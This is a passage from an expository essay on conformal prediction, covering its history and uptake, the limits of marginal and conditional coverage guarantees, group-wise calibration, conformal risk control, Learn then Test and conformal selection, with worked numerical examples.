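Even without a reliable count of papers, it is clear that research on conformal prediction has grown. Angelopoulos and Bates described the field in December 2022 as small but growing rapidly every year. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) refers to an "explosion of interest" among statisticians and machine-learning researchers over roughly the last decade. A review by Nguyen and colleagues covers 106 papers on applying the method to language models alone, a use that hardly existed when the *Gentle Introduction* appeared.

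Several free Python packages now implement the method. MAPIE is designed to work with scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, and TorchCP with PyTorch, which many researchers use for neural networks. Cordier, Blot and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Paris firm Quantmetry, present MAPIE in *Flexible and Systematic Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction via the MAPIE library* (2023). Henrik Boström, who wrote a third package, crepes, came from the older community. Boström's slides list papers on conformal regression from 2014 onwards, several of them with Linusson and Johansson.

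pepy.tech's page *crepes* showed 269,214 downloads in all by June 2026, with 20,682 in the latest 30 days. For MAPIE, Ecosyste.ms' page *mapie* gave 50,766 downloads in one month of 2024. These are not numbers of users, because automated systems often download a package again every time they test a program that needs it. Stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, require a person to click a button. MAPIE had 1,068 of them in May 2024, and OpenTrain's page on the MAPIE library gave 1,557 in June 2026. That is steady growth, but it suggests a specialist tool and not a standard part of machine learning. The developers are following the research into new areas, and the MAPIE roadmap for 2026 includes risk control for language models that grade other models' answers.

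Deployed systems are the hardest to count. Besides AstraZeneca, Nguyen and colleagues name *The Washington Post*, which uses the method to forecast election results, and Microsoft. They say Microsoft's Azure anomaly-detection framework is built on the method, but give no reference. In 2022, Angelopoulos and Bates knew of early clinical experiments but said that real deployments in hospitals were still to come. Organisations can use a method without announcing it, so this short list is weak evidence of how many systems exist.

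### Computing cost and presentation

The most obvious explanation for the delay is the heavy computation that full conformal prediction requires. Papadopoulos, in the discussion of Gammerman and Vovk's article, called this the method's only drawback. But he had helped remove it five years earlier with the split version, which needs much less computation. He reported that the split version did almost as well as the full one on standard test data, and just as well on very large collections. Heavy computation can explain why few people used the method between 1999 and 2002, but not why they ignored the split version for more than a decade afterwards.

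It may have had an indirect effect, because newcomers could easily miss the split version, which needs less computation. Fontana and colleagues note that the earliest works concentrated on the online setting. Gammerman and Vovk don't reach the split version until the eighth of their nine sections, so a reader who stopped halfway would have thought the more computationally demanding method was the only one.

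Many readers found the presentation forbidding. Shalizi called the 2005 book "badly-written" but full of interesting ideas, and complained that unnecessary detail and non-standard notation obscured its brilliantly clear central idea. Even Shafer, a co-author, recommended the 2007 article to people who wanted to learn the method without "wading into" the book.

The early way of reporting results was also more confusing than a prediction set. Gammerman and Vovk preferred to give a single label with two numbers: confidence, which is one minus the second-largest p-value among the labels, and credibility, which is the largest p-value. In one of their examples, the system classified a handwritten 6 as a 4, with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. The low credibility is a warning that no label fits the image well, but a user who looked only at the confidence would think the answer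 was almost certain. Two of the discussants, Alexey Chervonenkis and David Dowe, objected that the confidence figure could be too high, and a third, Xiaohui Liu, doubted that biologists would know where to set the cut-offs.

However, a 2006 review by James Law in *SIGACT News*, a computer science newsletter, found the book "very readable". The quotation comes from a bookseller, Schweitzer Online, and booksellers choose favourable ones, so it is weak evidence. A better objection is that clear accounts were available by 2008 but didn't lead to rapid uptake. Shafer thought the 2007 article an excellent explanation, and the 2008 tutorial works through small examples by hand.

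The *Gentle Introduction* can't have created the first large audience either, since it came out in the same month as the workshop that drew hundreds of people. It probably helped people who were already interested start using the method. In the comments on Hullman's post, a reader who had followed the subject for a couple of years still found the concept confusing and the term "p-value" unfortunate. Angelopoulos replied by restating the method without p-values and recommending the tutorial.

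### Demand and connections

Demand for measures of uncertainty grew over the period. According to Hullman, Jordan said at the 2021 workshop that measuring uncertainty had long been a niche topic in machine learning but that this might be changing. Angelopoulos and Bates attribute the change to the spread of machine learning into practical use, which convinced people that point predictions were not enough. Neural networks also made uncertainty harder to measure. Candès points out that the gap between their errors on training data and on new data is extreme, so intervals built from training errors fail especially badly.

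Better models may also have helped the method spread. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* describes the method as typically working best when the user already has a good model. As classifiers improved, the same guarantee came with smaller prediction sets, which made it more useful.

The timing fits only loosely, though. The Carnegie Mellon statisticians started their work by 2011, before neural networks became dominant in image recognition in 2012, and their early papers were about density estimation and regression. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues didn't test the method on large image classifiers until 2020. The cancer researchers also wanted reliable error rates well before deep learning. Demand explains well how large the field became after 2019, but it doesn't explain who started the growth or why they started it when they did.

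The remaining explanation, that the inventors had weak links to leading departments, fits statistics better than machine learning. It is not very convincing for machine learning because Vapnik was famous, the 1999 paper appeared at one of the field's main conferences, and Vovk had spent a year at a research centre in Stanford. Takeuchi had also lectured on the idea at Stanford in the 1970s, without effect. Shafer, himself a statistician, asked in the 2007 discussion how statisticians and machine-learning researchers could get full access to each other's traditions, and doubted that statistics departments would take the lead.

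Direct testimony also supports this explanation. Angelopoulos and Bates say who introduced them to the method, and Vovk remembers Wasserman's involvement as a landmark. The people in the chain then wrote papers together. Tibshirani's collaborators, for example, include Lei, Wasserman and Rinaldo from the Carnegie Mellon group, as well as Barber, Candès and Ramdas. The order of the papers supports Angelopoulos and Bates's account, though they could be expected to credit their own teachers generously. It seems likely that a few well-placed statisticians made the method respectable and easier to understand, and that demand from machine learning then drove most of its further spread.

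In other fields, too, people often introduced the method in person. Gammerman worked on it at Royal Holloway from the beginning and later co-authored the paper on chemical compounds. Luo and Bellotti took it from the same department to cancer researchers. A published proof was apparently not enough, and each new field needed someone who knew both the method and a problem it could solve.

Conformal prediction doesn't change how a model is trained. Papadopoulos considered this its most appealing feature in 2007, because it meant that the method could be applied to virtually any learning algorithm without modification. This was equally true in 1999, so it can't explain why the method began to spread when it did. But it may have been a precondition, because the statisticians and programmers who took up the method didn't need the cooperation of the people who trained the models. Researchers proposed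 training models directly to produce good prediction sets only from about 2020, when the method was already spreading.

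## Coverage on average and coverage for the case at hand

The rank argument proves only that coverage holds on average, over every calibration set the user might have drawn and every new case that might arrive. A hospital has one calibration set and treats particular patients, so it may want a more specific guarantee. The following table lists the main kinds of coverage, where X is the new input, Y is its true answer and C(X) is the prediction set.

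| Kind of coverage | Definition | Can a method guarantee it for any distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y is in C(X)) | Yes, for exchangeable cases |
| Given one calibration set | P(Y is in C(X), given the calibration set) | Yes, within a known margin, for independent draws |
| Within a group or class | P(Y is in C(X), given that X is in group G, or that Y is label y) | Yes, for groups chosen in advance, with enough cases in each |
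| Conditional | P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x), for every x | No, except where the same inputs keep recurring |

### What one calibration set delivers

Suppose the grower from the earlier example weighs 19 apples once, sets the threshold at 35 grams and keeps it all season. The share of later apples whose weight falls inside the interval is then fixed, though the grower doesn't know what it is. If the weights of those 19 apples happened to be easy to predict, the threshold is too low and coverage might be 80% until the grower recalibrates.

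The distribution of this number has an exact form if the cases are independent draws and no two scores are equal. Replace each calibration score with its percentile, meaning the share of all future cases that score no higher. Percentiles of independent draws are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, so the coverage it gives is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. For this number to equal p, one of the n must land at p, k − 1 must fall below it and n − k above it. The probability of this is proportional to

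p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k).

This curve is the beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is also Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. The mean is k/(n + 1), which is the marginal coverage, and the standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n). At a target of 90%, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
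|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

In the blog post *On conformal prediction*, the statistician John Cherian compares this spread with the effect of the "+ 1" in the threshold's position. With 100 calibration cases, leaving out the "+ 1" lowers average coverage from 90.1% to 89.1%, a drop of one percentage point compared with a spread of three. The correction shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the spread only in proportion to 1/√n, so with 1,000 cases the correction is about a tenth of the spread. Cherian concludes that the exact guarantee matters most for high coverage levels and small samples, and that the real contribution of split conformal prediction lies in the held-out data and the choice of score. (The post gives the first beta parameter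 for the conformal threshold as two too low, evidently a misprint, since its figure for average coverage agrees with the formula above.)

Users who worry about an unlucky calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 100 cases and a 90% target, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score, and coverage falls below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets. With the 96th smallest score, coverage falls below 90% for only about 2% of calibration sets. The drawback is larger prediction sets, because average coverage rises to 95%.

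*Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) notes that full conformal prediction has no comparable guarantee. One can construct a score for which roughly one large dataset in ten produces prediction sets that miss every future case, while the other nine have high enough coverage to bring the average up to the guaranteed level. This score is highly artificial, and ordinary scores may behave much better, but the general theory does not rule out such failures.

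### Always right for nine people in ten

With a large calibration set, coverage depends little on which apples happened to be drawn, but it can still differ between kinds of apple. Suppose 90% of the grower's apples are red and 10% are green, and the model learned almost entirely from red ones. Its errors are always below 30 grams for red apples and above 60 grams for green ones. Any threshold between 30 and 60 grams gives intervals that contain the true weight of every red apple and of no green apple. Overall coverage is still exactly the target, 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%.

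A diagnostic system whose prediction sets always contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients and never for the other 10% has a marginal coverage of 90%, as does a system that misses one patient in ten at random. Both satisfy the guarantee, but if the 10% share a skin colour or a rare disease, the first system fails all of them and the second fails only about a tenth of them. Collecting more calibration cases from the same population doesn't help, because the threshold is already right on average.

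Coverage can also differ between sets of different sizes, which matters because people tend to trust a set with one answer most. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and no set is empty. A set with both diagnoses can't be wrong, so all the errors are in sets with one. If 10% of all sets are wrong and 40% contain a single diagnosis, a quarter of those single diagnoses are wrong. In general, the error rate for single diagnoses is α divided by the share of sets that contain only one, so it is above α whenever some sets contain both. A reader commenting on Hullman's post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) calls this a serious communication problem, because users may assume that one-element sets are right at least 90% of the time.

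Empty sets can reverse the effect. In the iris example from the first section, 49 of the 82 wrong sets were empty. Of the 474 sets with one species, 33 (7%) were wrong, slightly below the 8% the method allowed. The marginal guarantee permits the error rate among one-species sets to be above or below 8%.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Ideally, each patient's set would contain the right diagnosis with 90% probability given all the information the model has about that patient. This is possible when the input takes only a few values, such as the variety of an apple, because each value appears many times in the calibration set. But two photographs are almost never identical. Vovk proved in 2012 that only useless methods can guarantee this conditional coverage for every distribution when inputs are continuous and no exact value has a positive probability of recurring.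 The slides *Recent Advances in Conformal Prediction* (Bach, 2025) also credit this result to a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman and the journal version of *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019).

If a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every distribution, then for every input x and every possible answer y, the set C(x) must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. At the 90% level, the interval for an ordinary apple's weight must include ten kilograms with probability at least 90%, and the same holds for a hundred kilograms. The interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A method could satisfy the condition without looking at any data, by returning every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. No method with the guarantee can be much more informative than that, even on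 simple, well-behaved data.

The proof uses two distributions that can't be distinguished from a sample. The first is the original orchard. The second is identical, except that one draw in a million produces a particular photograph, which can be any exact photograph, together with an apple of an absurd weight, say ten kilograms. An ordinary apple has zero probability of producing exactly the same image, so in the second orchard that photograph always comes with a ten-kilogram apple. A method with conditional coverage must therefore include ten kilograms in its prediction set for that photograph at least 90% of the time.

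However, a sample of 500 apples from the second orchard has at most a 0.05% chance of containing the odd apple, and without it the sample looks just like one from the first orchard. So in the first orchard, too, the method must include ten kilograms for that photograph at least 89.95% of the time. This figure approaches 90% as the odd apple becomes rarer, and the argument works for any photograph and any weight.

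The theorem rules out guaranteeing conditional coverage for every distribution, but a method can still come close to it on a particular dataset. Bach recommends scores whose distribution depends as little as possible on the input. If that distribution were the same for every input, a single threshold would give the right coverage everywhere. This is why dividing each residual by the typical error for similar cases often helps. In 2025, Bach and several co-authors extended the idea to predicting several numbers at once, such as a patient's blood glucose and cholesterol, by estimating how the errors vary and how they are correlated. These scores should make coverage more even across inputs, but the only proven guarantee is still the marginal one.

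One compromise is to require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, without listing the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to raise marginal coverage to 99%. Even if all the errors then fell on a single tenth of the population, only 10% of that group would get a set that misses the true answer. For groups as small as 1%, marginal coverage would have to be 99.9%, which usually means much larger sets.

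No method that guarantees this for every distribution can do much better than the crude method. If the inputs never repeat, some group of inputs belongs to exactly the people whose answers are the most surprising, and a guarantee for every group of a given size has to include that one. But a good 90% interval is supposed to leave out the most surprising answers, so a method with this guarantee has to produce wide intervals for everybody.

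### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

A practical remedy is to choose the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. The grower would sort the red and green apples into separate piles and compute a threshold for each. The same rank argument proves coverage within each pile, because exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group. The green apples would get wide intervals, but these would contain the true weight at least 90% of the time.

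Each group then needs at least nine calibration cases of its own to get a finite threshold at the 90% level, and the beta distribution of its coverage depends on the size of the group, not on the size of the whole calibration set. If a condition affects 2% of 500 calibration patients, the threshold for that group is the largest of ten scores. The group's coverage averages 91% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. Dividing patients by age, sex and skin colour at once produces many groups of this size.

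Calibrating by class makes the coverage guarantee hold separately for each true diagnosis, so it covers patients who really have melanoma as a group. The hospital doesn't know a new patient's true diagnosis, so the procedure decides whether to include each disease by comparing its score with a threshold from the calibration patients who had that disease. A disease with fewer than nine calibration patients has no finite threshold at 90% coverage, so it enters every set. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the procedure needs at least nine calibration images per class, or 9,000 in total, to give every class a finite threshold.

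Groups may also combine inputs and labels, such as melanoma patients over 70. The general method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, requires the user to define the groups without looking at the calibration answers, and each case must belong to only one group.

### Weighted guarantees for overlapping groups

Real groups overlap. A 75-year-old woman with dark skin belongs to at least three, and separate calibration for each would give her three different thresholds. In 2023 Isaac Gibbs, Cherian and Candès proposed a way to calibrate for all the groups together, and Duchi describes and extends their method.

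Their method starts from another way of writing conditional coverage. Let w(X) be a weight that depends on the input, and let H be 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for essentially every input if and only if

the average of w(X) × (H − (1 − α)) is 0

for every bounded weight function w. The impossibility theorem rules this out for all functions at once, but a method can achieve it for a limited family of them. A weight of 1 for patients over 70 and 0 for everyone else turns the equation into a statement about coverage among the over-70s. A weight equal to a patient's age gives coverage in a population where a patient of 80 is twice as likely to appear as an otherwise similar patient of 40.

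The threshold in this method varies with the input. In outline:

1. Choose a list of features, such as a constant, an indicator for each group and perhaps the patient's age. The threshold for a patient is a sum of these features, each multiplied by a coefficient.
2. For each candidate answer, add the new case and its score to the calibration cases.
3. Fit the coefficients by quantile regression. At the 90% level, this penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.
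4. Keep the candidate if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold for this patient.

If the only feature is a constant, the result is the usual single threshold. If the features are indicators for groups that don't overlap, each group gets its own threshold. When groups overlap, the regression finds coefficients that meet the target error rate in all of them together. The basic version's guarantee has a small error term, and a randomised version gives coverage of exactly 1 − α in every listed group. The method has to solve an optimisation problem for every new case, which can be slow.

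Duchi studies a cheaper version that fits the coefficients once, on the calibration cases alone. For one calibration set, the excess error in every listed group is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(α × d × log n / (n × g)),

where d is the number of features, g is the group's share of the population, and smaller terms are left out. The bound becomes looser as the list of groups grows or the groups shrink. In an experiment on photographs in 100 classes, Duchi measured coverage on random slices of a fifth of the data, and found that a variable threshold can give better coverage across them than a fixed one. The slower method of Gibbs and colleagues appears to do better still.

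These rates leave little room for improvement. *Two Fundamental Limits for Uncertainty Quantification in Predictive Inference* (Areces and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method of this general kind can approach the target faster than the order of √(d/n) for a family of weights of complexity d, and that the algorithm of Gibbs and colleagues reaches this rate. A longer list of groups therefore requires more labelled cases, however good the algorithm. Somebody also has to write the list, and a group that nobody thought of has only the marginal guarantee.

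### Whether the average is the wrong promise

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a series of blog posts that marginal guarantees are often not very useful. According to Hullman's reply, Recht's main complaint is that people want coverage given the input in front of them, which no distribution-free method can provide. Recht adds that it takes a very large calibration set to say with high confidence that a specific interval probably contains the truth. Another complaint is that conformal guarantees mix up the chance that the algorithm is right with the chance that a particular prediction is right.

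Recht also objects that researchers value guarantees whether or not the intervals are useful, since two data points are enough to produce sets with 95% coverage. With two calibration cases, split conformal prediction reaches that level only by including every possible answer. Recht has further doubts about decisions that change the data and about the value of intervals when people can correct their mistakes later.

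Hullman accepts these limitations but thinks Recht overlooks calibration by class and the relaxed forms of conditional coverage. Hullman also compares the complaint to an old one about confidence intervals, whose guarantee applies to the procedure and not to any particular interval. Because no method measures all the uncertainty in a prediction, Hullman thinks we have to judge a method by how people use it and what they would have used instead. In a follow-up, *conformal prediction and people* (2024), Hullman still often finds an imperfect measure of uncertainty more valuable than a point estimate alone.

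A few months later Hullman criticised both enthusiasts and sceptics in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024). A commentary in *Nature Medicine* had recommended conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Hullman objected that using a patient's own data to build the set does not guarantee coverage for that patient. Some sceptics made the opposite mistake and dismissed all conformal methods because the simplest version has only marginal coverage.

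Cherian's post is mostly about calibration sets, and Cherian concedes a good deal to Recht when comparing bias and spread. But with a thousand independent calibration cases, the spread in coverage between calibration sets is only about one percentage point, so where labelled data are plentiful, a large calibration set answers this part of the objection in practice.

Cherian questions whether coverage for each input is the right goal. If the pixels of a photograph determine what it shows, nothing about the label is random once the photograph is given. If the threshold is also fixed and the method involves no further randomness, the set either contains the right label or doesn't. Requiring at least 90% coverage for that photograph would then mean requiring the set to contain the right label every time. This argument works well for clear pictures of cats and dogs, but it is less convincing for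 a forecast of how a patient will respond to treatment, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

The dispute is partly about who uses the average. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) examines why statistical rules have outperformed clinicians' judgment in studies going back to the 1920s. Recht argues that one condition is that predictions are evaluated only on average. An insurer who pays thousands of claims has good reason to evaluate them this way. A reader of Hullman's later post who works with health insurance claims reported very good coverage over long periods, even through the Covid pandemic. This is only one person's account, but the guarantee suits that use. The same reader could see why an individual patient might not care about coverage over a population. A clinic may do well overall by ordering a biopsy whenever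 the predicted probability of a disease reaches 1%, but the biopsy may not make sense for a given patient.

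## Controlling errors other than a missed label

The guarantees described so far concern only whether the prediction set contains the true answer. But many errors come in degrees. A model that outlines a tumour on a scan can leave out 2% of it or half of it. Errors also differ in seriousness. In an MRI classification example from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), the loss is 100 when the prediction set omits a correct diagnosis of stroke, but only 0.1 when it omits a correct label of "normal".

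A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is for a case with a known answer, and the risk is the expected loss on a new case. Risk control means setting a threshold so that the risk stays below a chosen level. A coverage guarantee is the special case where the loss is 1 if the prediction set leaves out the true label and 0 otherwise.

### Conformal risk control

Suppose a model gives each pixel of a scan a probability of belonging to a tumour. The user marks every pixel whose probability is at least 1 − λ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, so a larger λ gives a larger region. The loss is the share of the tumour outside the region, which never increases as λ rises.

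*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing λ. Let B be the largest possible loss, n the number of calibration cases and α the highest acceptable risk. The user chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

or the largest λ available if none qualifies. If the cases are exchangeable and the loss never rises with λ, the expected loss on a new case is at most α. The theorem also requires a technical continuity condition and a loss of at most α for every case at the largest λ. The tumour example meets this last requirement because marking the whole scan misses nothing.

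With 99 calibration scans, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the condition is 0.99 × (average loss) + 0.01 ≤ 0.05, so the average calibration loss can be at most 0.04/0.99, or about 0.040. Suppose it is 0.090 at λ = 0.5, 0.047 at λ = 0.8 and 0.038 at λ = 0.9. If these are the only settings, the user has to choose 0.9, because 0.047 is below the 5% target but above the 0.040 limit.

The term B/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible loss on the new case, as the "+ 1" does in split conformal prediction. The two methods are identical when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For the grower's 19 apples and α = 0.1, the number of misses plus one may be at most 20 × 0.1 = 2. At most one apple may therefore fall outside its interval, and the smallest margin that achieves this is 35 grams, as before.

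The proof compares the chosen λ with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The user could find λ′ only by also knowing the new case's loss.

1. The definition of λ′ treats the n + 1 cases alike, and exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore at most α.
2. The rule uses B in place of the new case's unknown loss. Any setting that passes with B would also pass with the real loss, so the chosen λ is at least as large as λ′.
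3. The loss never rises with λ, so the new case's loss at the chosen λ is no larger than at λ′. Its expected value is therefore at most α.

Only the third step needs the loss to be monotone, which here means that it never rises with λ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the rule is not much more conservative than necessary. For independent cases and losses that vary smoothly enough, the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 3% in the example with 99 scans. They tested the rule on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 images for calibration, 781 for testing and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp area per image, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. The missed share was probably above 10% in nearly half of the splits, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the average over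 calibration sets.

It is also an average over images, so the model could meet the target while completely missing one polyp in ten. A doctor who worries most about such cases could choose a loss that equals 1 when more than half of the polyp is outside the region and 0 otherwise. Neither loss limits how much healthy tissue the region includes.

### Losses that can rise with the setting

The share of the marked region that is healthy tissue is also a loss, but it isn't monotone. Enlarging the region may add mostly tumour or mostly healthy tissue, so the share can rise or fall.

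For losses like this, the rule can fail badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example where the loss at every setting but the last is drawn independently at random. Suppose each of these losses is 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise, the target is 10%, and there are 19 calibration cases. A setting passes if at most one of the 19 cases has a loss of 1, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. With ten such settings, the risk is only 3%, because the rule usually rejects them all and ends at the last setting, where the loss is zero. With 100 settings the risk is 19%, and with 1,000 it is 30%, because at least one of the 1,000 almost always passes by chance.

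A simple remedy is to replace the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any larger one. The new loss is monotone, so the guarantee holds, but the result can be far too cautious unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

Another remedy is to collect more calibration cases. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with m settings and n independent calibration cases, the risk exceeds the target by at most a constant times √(log m / n), as long as the last setting is safe on average. For 100 settings and a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 with 10,000. They also show that the rule can't achieve a better rate in general.

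*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) starts from the third step of the proof. It replaces monotonicity with stability, meaning that adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the resulting loss. The user estimates the instability and lowers the target by that amount. For the share of healthy tissue in the polyp images, the estimate was about 0.007 percentage points, so the original rule was safe in practice. But the estimate comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves proving its reliability for future work.

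### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

Users may want a guarantee for the one calibration set they have. Bates and colleagues offered this before conformal risk control existed. Their method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the risk at the chosen setting is at most α. If α is 5% and δ is 10%, at least nine calibration sets in ten lead to a setting with a risk of 5% or less, but the guarantee doesn't limit the risk for the rest. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk over all calibration sets is at most 5%, so half of them could lead to a risk of 6% if the other half averaged 4% or less.

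Their method adds a safety margin to the average calibration loss at each setting of λ. It then chooses the smallest λ for which this sum is below α at that setting and all larger ones. For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest valid margin is √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. This method also requires a monotone loss, and it assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

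*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) keeps the high-probability promise but drops monotonicity. It treats each setting as a separate hypothesis test:

1. List the settings in advance. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its risk is above α.
2. Compute a p-value from the calibration losses, so that an unsafe setting has a p-value of u or less with probability at most u.
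3. Certify the settings with small enough p-values, correcting for the number of tests.

*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) includes a simple p-value in its version of the algorithm, again derived from Hoeffding's inequality. If r is the average calibration loss at that setting, the p-value is e^(−2n(α − r)²) when r is at most α, and 1 otherwise. With n = 1,000 cases, α = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the p-value is e^(−3.2), about 0.04.

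The correction is necessary because about ten of 100 unsafe settings would pass if each had a 10% chance of passing. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, so with 100 settings and δ = 0.1, a setting passes only if its p-value is 0.001 or less. Fixed-sequence testing is often less demanding. The user orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually with the most promising first, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The method can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

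The method does not require the risk to rise or fall smoothly from one setting to the next. A bad ordering of the settings reduces the number it certifies, but the guarantee still holds. The user may choose any certified setting, even by looking at the same data again. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

A guarantee that holds with high probability requires a larger margin than one that holds on average. This table gives the highest average calibration loss that passes when α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The last two columns use Hoeffding's inequality.

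| Calibration cases | Conformal risk control | Fixed-sequence testing | Bonferroni, 100 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.040 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.016 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

"None" means that a setting would fail even with no calibration errors. Sharper inequalities, which both groups recommend, make the requirements in the last two columns less strict.

Learn then Test can also control several risks at once. A setting passes only if the largest of its p-values, one for each risk, is small enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this for an image classifier that had to reject unfamiliar pictures and return prediction sets for the rest. The limits were 5% for wrongly rejecting ordinary pictures and 1% for prediction sets that missed the true label, with δ = 0.1. The system correctly rejected more than 99% of pictures from a different collection. With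 one way of ordering the tests, it broke the limits in 10% of trials, the maximum that δ allows.

Another use is abstention, where a classifier answers only when its top softmax value exceeds λ, to limit the error rate among its answers. This error rate isn't monotone in λ, because raising λ can remove right answers and leave confident wrong ones. Angelopoulos compared the methods on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. Accuracy under conformal risk control was very slightly below the target without the stability correction and slightly above the target with it. Accuracy under Learn then Test was well above the target, which means the classifier declined more images than it had to.

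### Picking which cases to trust

Suppose a drug company can test only a few of several thousand compounds and wants most of the ones it tests to be active. It might pick the compounds whose prediction set contains only "active". *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) tried this on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the picks were inactive, and even at 99% coverage, more than 35% were. Coverage was correct over all compounds, but most sets contained both answers and so could not be wrong. The errors were therefore concentrated among the picks, as with the single diagnoses in the previous section.

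Their alternative, conformal selection, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad cases among those picked, with the share counted as zero when the method picks nothing. A bad case can be an inactive compound or a case where the model's output is wrong.

To see how it works, suppose the apple grower wants apples heavier than 150 grams, and the model predicts 185 for one of them. The apple is bad only if the model has overestimated its weight by at least 35 grams. If there are no ties, the conformal p-value is

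p = (1 + number of calibration cases overestimated by more than 35 grams)/(n + 1).

If this happened with two of 99 calibration apples, p is 0.03. The chance that an apple is bad and has a p-value of t or less is at most t.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests, then sets how many cases to pick. With m candidates and a target rate q, it sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and picks the k cases with the smallest p-values. For five apples with p-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60 and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the grower picks the first three. Roughly speaking, a cut-off of qk/m lets through at most m × qk/m = qk bad cases on average, which is a share q of the k picks. The full proof is harder because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

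Here are the averages over 100 random splits of the HIV data, with about 8,000 candidates in each:

| Target rate | Share of picks that were inactive | Compounds picked | Share of active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 27 | 8% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64 | 17% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41% |

The method met every target, but at the 10% target it left out more than nine in ten active compounds. That may be acceptable to a company with a budget for 30 tests, but not to a doctor screening for a dangerous disease.

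The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of bad picks in one dataset can be much higher, as Song, Jin and Candès (2026) warn in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. Users also lose the guarantee if they raise the target after seeing too few picks. Song and colleagues simulate the joint distribution of the p-values, which is the same for any data and model, to get an upper bound on the share of bad picks. The bound holds at every cut-off at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so users can look at the results before choosing a cut-off.

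*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal selection on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, or core structures. With a 20% target, the false discovery rate was 16.5% when the calibration molecules also had new scaffolds, but 30.3% when they shared scaffolds with the training data. The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so calibrating on them made the new molecules' p-values too small. Even with suitable calibration, apparently about a third of all picks pooled across the trials were bad. The average rate was presumably lower because some trials had few or no picks. The picks were hardly better than the same number taken from the top of the model's ranking, but conformal selection adds a rule for how far down the ranking to go.

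*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the method from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss, such as the money wasted on an inactive compound. The user can limit either the average loss per accepted case or the total loss. The two limits can lead to very different decisions. For example, a system could keep the expected total loss within a limit of 50 by accepting 100 of 1,000 cases, even if the accepted cases had an average loss of 0.5 each.

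### Who scores the calibration cases

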